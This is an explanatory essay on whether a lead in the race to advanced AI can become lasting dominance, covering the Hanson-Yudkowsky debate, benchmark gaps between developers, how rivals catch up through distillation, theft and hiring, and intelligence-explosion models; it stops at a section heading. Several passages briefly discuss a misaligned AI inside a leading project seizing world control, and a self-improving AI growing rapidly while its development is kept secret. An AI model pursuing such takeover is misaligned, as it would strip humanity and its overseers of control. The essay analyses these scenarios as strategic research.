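# Whether a lead in the race to advanced AI lasts or rivals unite against the leader

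## What a lead is and what the dispute is about

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military power. The best systems are close in ability, so a standing question in AI strategy is what would happen if one party got clearly ahead. It might turn its lead into lasting dominance, or its rivals might combine against it and end its lead. A deadlock might also persist, in which no party or coalition can gain by moving against the others.

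For now the contenders are companies and states. Later they may include AI systems with their own aims, and many writers on the subject worry about those more than about any government. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) thinks an AI with the wrong aims inside the leading project might take over the world, but he does not expect a human group to do so. He thinks people who controlled their AI might hold back and use its abilities to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

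### The terms

The leader is the party with the most advanced capability, and a follower is any rival behind it. Near-parity means that several parties are so close that none can safely ignore the others.

A lead can be measured in time or in capability. The time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. The capability gap is how much more capable the leader is at a given moment, as a difference or a ratio. A time lead is a poor guide to the leader's power unless the pace of progress is also known. If the follower is six months behind, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable when capability doubles every two years, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month.

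Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, also describes a test from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test could last only a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. People who argue about "slow" takeoff don't always notice that they are using different definitions.

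People who expect a quick takeoff usually do so because they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive one: AI writing better AI software, AI designing better chips, and AI and robots building more chips. Forethought expects the software loop to start first, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

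Bostrom also coined the term decisive strategic advantage, for a level of advantage sufficient for complete world domination. The bar moves with the competition. As the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that would have won the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may be a much higher bar than the power to destroy. A state with enough nuclear missiles can wreck its rivals without being able to rule them. (There is an economic relative, decisive economic advantage, in which feedback makes an initial lead grow until the follower can no longer restore balance.)

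A party with such an advantage might form a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or a moral code that everyone follows because everyone enforces it would all qualify. A singleton could also form without conquest, if a coalition grew to include everybody and could enforce its decisions. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, and that good surveillance could make it permanent. Permanence would help if the singleton were good, but if it went bad, there would be no neighbouring state to overtake it, take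 in its emigrants or show an alternative.

In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which no party can do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. It need not be good for anyone. For example, two armed states may both wish they had spent the money on something else, yet neither dares to disarm alone.

### One project or many

The dispute took its classic form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects these posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011.

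*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting "a fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours. He imagined a small team with a few new insights, working on "a brain in a box in a basement". He reasoned that, until now, whatever did the improving stayed nearly fixed while its products got better. For example, evolution produced cats without being redesigned by them, and human brains produced science, which has hardly altered the brain. An AI that can rewrite its own design breaks this pattern, because each improvement also makes it better at improving itself. Below some threshold, the AI is too weak to do anything useful to itself, and its capability stays flat. Above that threshold, its capability grows explosively. If that is right, a project that crosses the threshold even slightly before its rivals can leave them far behind. Bostrom adds that an agency with a decisive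 lead could use its superiority to stop others from catching up.

Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and believed Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team pioneered the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but then lost most of its funding and dispersed without displacing anyone. Hanson argued that this happened because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as the few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

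Hanson read the longer record the same way. When farming spread, roughly half of the change came from farmers taking over territory and half from their neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution, but it did not take over the world. Only the first humans displaced their rivals almost completely, and they had little ability to share their advantages with those rivals. Hanson attributed the milder outcomes of farming and industry mainly to information leaking more easily.

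Hanson guessed that for an AI to grow within a week from unimportant to able to take over the world, its capability would have to rise by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings. It would have to double at least every three hours all week. Yudkowsky answered that he had a different path in mind, with some years of work up to a critical point, then a rise of two to six orders of magnitude (about 7 to 20 doublings) to reach molecular nanotechnology, and further growth after that. He said his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson replied that if the AI were visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

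Hanson and Yudkowsky both had little data. Hanson generalised from three transitions (humans, farming, industry), Yudkowsky from two (the origin of life and the origin of human minds), and each thought the other had chosen the wrong ones. Hanson also expected the first human-level machines to be copies of scanned human brains. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, notes that machine learning has since progressed much faster than brain uploading, and that this makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was. The missed prediction seems to weaken his case less on this question, because the claim that innovation comes in many small pieces from many contributors doesn't depend on which kind of machine arrives first.

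Christiano later became the main defender of the gradual view. His slogan, as Kokotajlo reports it, is that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo paraphrases the argument people build on this slogan as follows. Sudden jumps in technology are rare, and one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Trade and theft spread what each project learns, so there will always be others only slightly less powerful, and coalitions will offset the frontrunner's edge. Kokotajlo argues that one project could still gain a decisive advantage in such a world, though in his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he calls one of his key arguments flawed.

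The two camps disagree less than this suggests. In a comment on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Christiano agreed that very fast change could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. So much of the disagreement is about how fast and unexpected the change will be, and the rest is about what a big lead would do.

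Yudkowsky's own map of the possibilities is useful here, because it leaves room for both views:

- On smooth ground, nobody takes everything, even if the parties share nothing.
- On steep ground, a party that pulls ahead while everyone hoards will dominate through compound growth. If they share, the foremost party controls only a small part of the progress.
- Where there are cliffs, the parties may share everything up to a certain day, and the next discovery still gives one of them the option of taking over.

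He thought AI belonged among the cliffs. Hanson said he had yet to see the argument for that. Hanson also warned that any new technology can look like a total war, and that a total war exists as soon as a substantial group believes in it. His warning fits the cliffs best, because there sharing and hoarding can each be an equilibrium, since what a party should do depends on what it expects the others to do. Saying that a race is inevitable can then help cause one.

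### Three claims that travel together

Someone who predicts that a country or company will "win" at AI is usually claiming that a lead exists, that it lasts, and that it is large enough for the leader to dominate everyone else combined. Each claim needs different evidence, and it is easy to prove one and assume the other two.

The atomic bomb illustrates the difference between having a lead, keeping it, and having one large enough to dominate the world. In 1945 only the United States had the bomb. Four years later the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the Manhattan Project, had built its own. The reading group could not settle whether the American lead was ever large enough for domination. One participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities at once with its few bombs and quickly making more. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already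 survived losing a very large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and might well have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. KatjaGrace added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group inside it would have found domination much harder.

The claims also depend on each other. A sufficiently large lead needs to last only until its owner uses it, and using it to suppress rivals also makes it last. A small lead can last indefinitely without giving its owner power over anyone, as might happen if a company stayed three months ahead for a decade.

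The reading group worked from an estimate that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano remarked that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A larger project needs a smaller rise, so one that spends a hundred billion dollars needs only a 100-fold rise to reach the same ten trillion dollars.

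Another participant objected that ruling doesn't require owning half the economy, since it might be enough to outmatch the important armies or to steal faster than others produce. Christiano doubted the part about theft. From the outside, AI looked to him better suited to production than to war, and he thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to rob the world without serious repercussions. The one exception he allowed was that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if AI research capacity abruptly went from a minor resource to the most important one.

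This arithmetic assumes that "everyone else" acts as one, which they may not do. The same discussion covered the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred men with better weapons defeated millions. Much of their success was due to disease and to local rebels who joined the Spanish side expecting to come out ahead. Some participants concluded that the Spanish never had a decisive advantage of their own. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have local help too, perhaps as the strategic adviser to one side in a human war. In his view, a leader doesn't have to be stronger than all its rivals combined if it can keep them from uniting or recruit some of them. The size of the lead needed therefore depends on whether weaker parties can form a lasting coalition.

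### The lead as an argument for policy

Since 2024 the idea has figured in political debate, mostly in the United States. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies uses AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offers a widening group of countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. In international relations, balancing means joining others against the strongest party, and bandwagoning means joining the strongest party. Amodei's plan is meant to encourage bandwagoning, so that the coalition forms around the leader.

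In *the free world must prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth, and sensors that worked at night and in dust storms, a difference in technology that he stresses was not godlike.

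Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, identifies four assumptions behind this kind of argument. The first is that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, and the second is that American dominance would be good. The third is that the United States could build such AI soon enough to justify the investment. The fourth is that racing would remain the best bet after China reacted, whether with its own project or, in the extreme case, with a pre-emptive strike. In his account, advocates mostly argue for the fourth and give the others less attention.

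He also doubts that being much more powerful is enough to impose one's will. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed each time to secure the government it wanted. Superior weapons were enough to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait in 1991, but not to remake Iraq later. Aschenbrenner's comparison is therefore good evidence that a modest technological gap can win battles, but much weaker evidence that it can settle whose values prevail afterwards.

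Part of the difficulty is that a democracy wants to win without causing morally unacceptable harm. An AI acting for itself might not care about the harm, so winning could be easier for it. Mateusz makes the related point that an AI might be able to overthrow or badly destabilise civilisation and still be no use to a government that wants to reorder the world reliably in its own favour.

He then asks what happens if the United States races and gains a large but not decisive advantage. It might be sure of eventually winning a war against a rival bloc, but with sizable losses, or it might only bargain from a stronger position. If the two sides instead advance at about the same pace, he expects something like the Cold War, with proxy wars, displays of force, and neither side daring to strike first.

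## How large leads are today and how rivals catch up

Leads in AI currently last weeks or months, and there is hardly any lead at the very top. Most estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from models' scores on many standard tests, or benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete.

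Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. At that pace, a one-point gain takes about 26 days.

### The gaps between developers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it set a record of 174 points, five more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored in September (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A five-point gain takes 4.3 months at the usual pace, but OpenAI roughly tied Fable 5.2 about a week later with GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names them as the two models at the top of the index. The 4.3-month figure assumes that a rival starts from its last published model, when it may already have its next one nearly ready.

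Converting points into months also depends on which rate of improvement counts as normal. Models without step-by-step reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate a gain of five points would take ten months. The step from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2 took about two months.

Epoch AI's figures up to mid-August 2026 cover more developers. The last column converts the gap at 14 points a year.

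| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 3 weeks |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 months |
| Google (US) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 months |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 months |
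| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 months |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 months |

Two companies held the American lead last summer. Moonshot's model scored about as well as Google's best and slightly better than those of xAI and Meta, though Google has since released Gemini 4. Every record-holder since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14 months.

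Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the numbers that training produces) and run or modify it. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so the gap between open and closed models largely overlaps with the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI estimated the gap between open and closed models at three months in October 2025, and later at four months for the first part of 2026. The newsletter writer Linford (2026) gives 4.4 months for September in *Nvidia's 'run fast' splits the AI industry*. If anything, the gap has grown a little. Epoch also reported an average gap of eight points for 2026, which would be nearly seven months on the trend line instead of four, so converting points to months gives only rough figures.

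### Who has been first, and for how long

OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. By Epoch AI's count, 17 more models had led by June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of those leads, at 98 days.

The leading model has changed more often than the leading company. In Epoch AI's list of record-holders, first place changed company nine times between February 2024 and June 2026, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic took it from OpenAI twice in 2024, for 40 and 84 days. Google took it twice in 2025, for two to three weeks each time. OpenAI regained it each time, and led for about 86% of the days between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. This looks more like one strong company that others briefly overtook than an open race.

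Yet OpenAI never got out of its rivals' reach during its long run in the lead. Its widest margin after 2023 came in December 2024, when o1 scored 7.5 points above the best model from any other company. Five weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model was within three points of o1.

Some of the changes at the top are too small to mean much. Epoch declares a new leader after any increase in the top score, even one well inside the margin of error, and it recalculates old scores as new tests come in. Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in Epoch's figures from early summer 2026, but 0.8 points ahead by September.

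### Why public scores may misstate the lead

Outsiders can test only what a developer lets them use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

The previous versions show how this distorts a ranking. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers could not examine Mythos 5, and Fable 5 either refused questions that its safeguards flagged or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded this substitution on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Testers had to decide whether to count refusals as failures, so a published score could understate the capability Anthropic had in-house.

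Models still in development raise the same problem. A developer that waits three months before releasing a model looks 3.5 points weaker than it is. The measured gap between developers is still accurate if they all wait equally long, but it understates the lead if the leader keeps its best model for its own research while a follower releases its model immediately. Such hidden capability would also complicate any agreement to slow down.

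A model can leave the market without its owner losing any capability. In 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* links the interruption to American export controls.

Another problem is that top models can score close to the maximum on some tests. Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks. These scores leave little room for a stronger model to do better, so such tests may make the leaders look closer together than they are. Even the leaders can still fall short on harder tests. When Hong gave six models, including both leaders, real work from Epoch's office, none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

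Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was 3.7 points behind. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models tune more aggressively, which would make their gap look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models?* supports this with 17 benchmarks, on which open models were about four to six months behind when the questions were public but eight to ten months behind when they were private. A developer cannot train on questions it has never seen, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the truth.

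Finally, a score depends on how much computing the model may use. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, and the Pro version, which uses more computing on each answer, scored three points higher, equivalent to eleven weeks of progress on the trend line. A score also doesn't reflect how many copies of a model its owner can run. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If two countries had equally good models but one could run seven times as many copies, that country would have a large advantage.

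### How followers catch up

Rivals catch up partly through their own parallel work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have large research staffs and plenty of chips, and they would probably overtake each other now and then even if nothing leaked. The rest of the catching up comes from diffusion, the spread of the leader's advances to others.

**Published research.** OpenAI showed its first reasoning models in September 2024 but did not publish how it had trained them. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with its weights and a paper on its method. It seems that just knowing that something works can be a large part of what a follower needs. DeepSeek's paper then gave everyone else the method as well. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest at about that time.

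Followers can also catch up with less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5's score in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 came out, with about a seventh of the training compute. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much of the reduction came from published ideas, how much from DeepSeek's own, and how much from copying.

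In distillation, a follower trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. It buys ordinary access to the stronger model, sends it a very large number of questions, and trains on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.

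The written reasoning that leads to an answer is especially useful for distillation, because it shows the student model how to get there. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic's replication tests signal a security threshold* that Anthropic sealed Claude's reasoning in October 2026 to prevent distillation. Osmani, a software engineer who reviewed Fable 5 on his blog, describes a further guard whose mechanism Anthropic keeps secret, since publishing it would help attackers get round it. He complains that ordinary users may get more cautious treatment without being told. These measures show that Anthropic thinks distillation is worth stopping, even at some inconvenience to paying customers. It is harder to say how much followers gain from distillation. Copying answers can bring a follower close to the leader but is unlikely to put it ahead.

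**Staff moves.** Meta is the best test of how much hiring can help a company catch up. Its Llama 4 Maverick was 11.6 points below the record in April 2025. That summer Meta set up a new laboratory and hired researchers from its rivals. Its next major model, Muse Spark, was 6 points below the record in April 2026. The gap had roughly halved in a year, although Meta was also spending heavily on chips. By August the gap had grown again to more than 7 points. New staff's knowledge of a rival's methods is most useful when they arrive and becomes less useful over time.

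A rival that steals a model's weights gets all of the model's capabilities without paying to train it. Public evidence is thin, as one would expect of successful theft. In 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model spread on file-sharing networks within about a week of their release to approved researchers. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. Neither case shows how well a company can protect the weights of its best unreleased model from a determined state, because Meta had already shared its model with many people and Ding was accused of taking designs rather than weights.

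A follower with enough chips can reproduce the leader's results independently. Chinese companies buy chips legally, and some apparently buy them illegally too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, enough for a large training cluster but far too few to close a gap between countries.

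### What holds followers back

Secrecy helps against most of these channels but does little against rivals who make the same discoveries independently. The leading companies have become more secretive, but they have to weigh secrecy against sales, since any paying customer could in principle be collecting a model's answers for a rival.

Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage in computing at about tenfold and attributes the seven-month lead over China to that advantage and the export controls that protect it. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Stewart cites Epoch research that finds China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply.

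But if ten times the computing gives a lead of only seven months, followers must be making up much of the difference by other means. More computing does not guarantee a lead among American companies either. Epoch speculatively estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much computing to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored three points higher.

Transformer argues that a seven-month lead is still valuable because it gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defences before dangerous capabilities spread. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test that gives this some support. The open-weight Chinese model GLM 5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

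### If progress ran ten times faster

At ten times today's pace, the index would rise by 140 points a year. A follower still four months behind would then trail by 47 points, almost the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2. If its delay also shrank tenfold, to 12 days, it would trail by fewer than five points, as it does now. Whether the gap grows therefore depends on whether each channel can speed up as much as the research does.

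Progress on the index sped up by about 90% in April 2024, according to Epoch AI, and followers kept up well enough to shorten the leads. But people were doing most of the research, at both leaders and followers. A much larger speed-up, such as tenfold, would presumably come from AI doing the research, and anything that has to wait for people would then fall behind.

Staff moves would lose the most value as a way for rivals to catch up. A new employee's knowledge would lose nearly 12 points of freshness during a month's notice, and a year like the one Meta needed would correspond to ten years at the present pace. Published research would lose only slightly less value. An AI could read a paper and try its method within hours, but a leader that expected to pull away would have little reason to publish.

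Distillation could keep working, since software can do nearly all of it, but only while the leader keeps selling access to its newest models. If the leader kept those models for its own research, rivals would immediately lose access to them and have to learn from a product that was already many points behind.

Theft looks like the most robust way for a rival to catch up. Copying the weights might take only hours or days, and if AI systems do the leader's research, the thief also gets the systems that do it. But the copy would fall behind the leader's models by almost three points a week, so the thief would need either lasting access to the leader's computers or the means to continue the research alone.

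Getting more chips is the way of catching up that rivals can speed up least, because factories and data centres take years to build and smuggling networks take time to grow. Both sides would have to start with roughly the chips they already had. A Chinese project that stole the best American model on the first day would have an equally good model, but with a seventh of the hardware it could run only about a seventh as many copies, and it would probably start to fall behind again at once.

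## How the speed of takeoff changes what a time lead is worth

When AI progress speeds up, a six-month lead becomes more valuable but also harder to keep. In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that one project could win even a gradual takeoff because its lead would become more valuable. He later found that he had overlooked that the lead would also become harder to keep.

### An argument from the industrial era

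Kokotajlo concludes that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. He imagines rating the military strength of countries from different years the way chess players are rated, where a player 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. At sea, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships soon made those steamships obsolete too.

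A thirty-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era, but no great power ever had one over the others. Britain put the battleship HMS Dreadnought into service in 1906, and Germany had a ship of the same type three years later.

Kokotajlo then applied this to Christiano's picture of an Industrial Revolution sped up 10 to 100 times. At 10 times the pace, thirty years of progress fit into three years, so a three-year lead should be enough. At 100 times the pace, a lead of less than four months should be enough. He thought leads of this length were fairly common in technology, and saw at least a 30% chance that such a takeoff would put a decisive advantage within reach of a single project or AI.

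Today's leads are short by this measure. The seven-month gap between American and Chinese models would be worth thirty years in the industrial era only if technology in general advanced about 50 times as fast as it did then. A new model typically stays in first place for about seven weeks. For that lead to be worth as much, technology would have to advance more than 200 times as fast, which is above Christiano's range.

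The leader also has to keep its secrets and stay funded. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because people and institutions would work much as they do now. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and the expertise. Kokotajlo answered that an entire economy leaks far more than one AI project does, and that the project has to keep its secrets for only a few years. He also expected investors to stay patient, since DeepMind had lost money for years at its parent company's expense.

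He described a future in which the leading companies "go quiet" and stop sharing what they learn. The frontrunner starts a year ahead, but leaks cut its lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress, but at 10 to 100 times the industrial pace, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. The frontrunner would therefore pass the thirty-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

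The naval comparison has another weakness. A reader of Kokotajlo's later review pointed out that a lead in software threatens nobody until its owner turns it into something else, such as weapons. An AI might design a better warship in an afternoon, but a shipyard would still need years to build it unless AI also sped up construction.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo used a toy model to dispute a claim he often heard, that a project could take over the world only if it innovated faster than everyone else combined. In the model, projects publish some of the ideas they discover and hoard the rest. Each project can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard, so the project with the biggest hoard has the most ideas to work with, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. If having more ideas makes a project faster at finding new ones, the leading project's advantage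 over the next one keeps growing.

A few months later he saw the mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). In the model, the lead in ideas grows, but his historical argument was about a lead in years.

Suppose first that nobody shares anything. The leader has 1,100 ideas, the follower has 1,000, and both double their stock every year. Five years later they have 35,200 and 32,000, so the lead has grown from 100 ideas to 3,200. But the follower needs seven weeks to reach the leader's current total, just as it did at the start. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

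A lead in ideas is worth less time when public sharing speeds up progress. A lead of 100 ideas is worth a year over a follower that gains 100 ideas a year. If the follower gains 1,000 a year because everyone is publishing faster, the same lead is worth about five weeks. In Kokotajlo's example, the leader finds 10% of its new ideas in-house and gets 90% from public sources, so most of the acceleration comes from ideas that help both sides equally.

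Two calculations about speed seem to contradict each other because they hold different things fixed. If the follower stays six months behind, the capability gap grows from 1.4-fold to 64-fold when capability doubles monthly instead of yearly. It is reasonable to assume a fixed six-month lag if each party has to make all the progress by itself. If both parties rely mostly on shared ideas, a speed-up barely changes the lead in ideas and shrinks the time lead.

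The toy model also gives a rough idea of how much a leader needs to hoard. Suppose the leader gains 100 ideas a year at the old pace and begins three years ahead. Suppose also that the follower gets only the ideas the leader shares. This assumption favours the leader, since a real follower would also make its own discoveries. The leader then needs a lead of 3,000 ideas, or thirty years' worth at the old pace.

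| Share of the leader's new ideas found in-house | Time needed at the old pace | At 10 times the pace | At 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 243 years | 24 years | 2.4 years |
| 30% | 63 years | 6.3 years | 7.6 months |
| 50% | 27 years | 2.7 years | 3.2 months |

A leader that does 10% of the strategically relevant research in-house has little hope unless the takeoff is extremely fast or very long. Kokotajlo reached a similar view by intuition. He wrote that keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. But he also thought that a corporation doing 30% of the research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. On these numbers, his second claim holds at 100 times the old pace but is doubtful at 10 times.

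One reader asked whether the power to dominate comes from the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, in which case the shrinking time lead might not matter. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and said he would like to see data on whether the lead needed for domination has shortened as innovation has sped up. He still thinks a decisive advantage is more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, because leaks and spying depend partly on people and so won't speed up as much as the technology.

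### When AI improves its own software

The toy model takes the pace of progress as given. In an intelligence explosion, the pace depends on how good the AI already is, so who starts one first matters a great deal.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied this in 2025 for the case where AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far.

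Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling of software takes 12 months. If r is 2, the next doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and progress explodes. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If r is 0.5, the next doublings take 24, 48 and 96 months, so progress keeps slowing. Fully automating research is therefore not enough to cause an explosion.

The value of r determines whether a fixed time lead gives the leader a growing or shrinking software advantage. Suppose two companies have the same chips and share nothing, and one stays six months behind the other. With r at 2, the leader's software is 1.3 times as good as the follower's at the start, 1.8 times after two years, 5 times after three years and more than 50 times after 40 months. With r at 1, the ratio stays at 1.4, and with r at 0.5 it shrinks.

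Under the formula, software reaches infinity after 41 months, which is impossible. If software runs into a limit, the leader reaches it first and the follower reaches it six months later, closing the gap. The explosion would then give the leader a brief period of great superiority, and the lasting effect would depend on what the leader did during that time.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden simulated such an explosion using rough guesses for r, the distance to the limits of software, and how much parallel researchers duplicate each other's work. They put the chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. At three times today's pace, a company that stayed four months ahead would lead by as much progress as a company that is a year ahead today.

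Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops the assumption that AI can already do everything. He splits progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing yields on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough, because with efficiency gains alone the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and with capability gains alone the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

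Capability and efficiency each have their own return, which works like r. Tadepalli uses data on recent progress to estimate a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

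Even if 1.07 is right, the explosion would start slowly. In the simple arithmetic above, each doubling would take only about 4% less time than the one before, and the eleventh would still take 64% as long as the first. It might not feel like an explosion for years, and a leader would gain much less from it than from one with a return of 2.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared has been 9% a point. In a normal year the index rises 14 points, so a gain of 15% a point would compound to a sevenfold rise in research productivity, and 9% to slightly more than a threefold rise. The feedback loop was therefore still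 too weak in September 2026 to sustain acceleration, but they think it has been getting stronger and may pass the threshold soon.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

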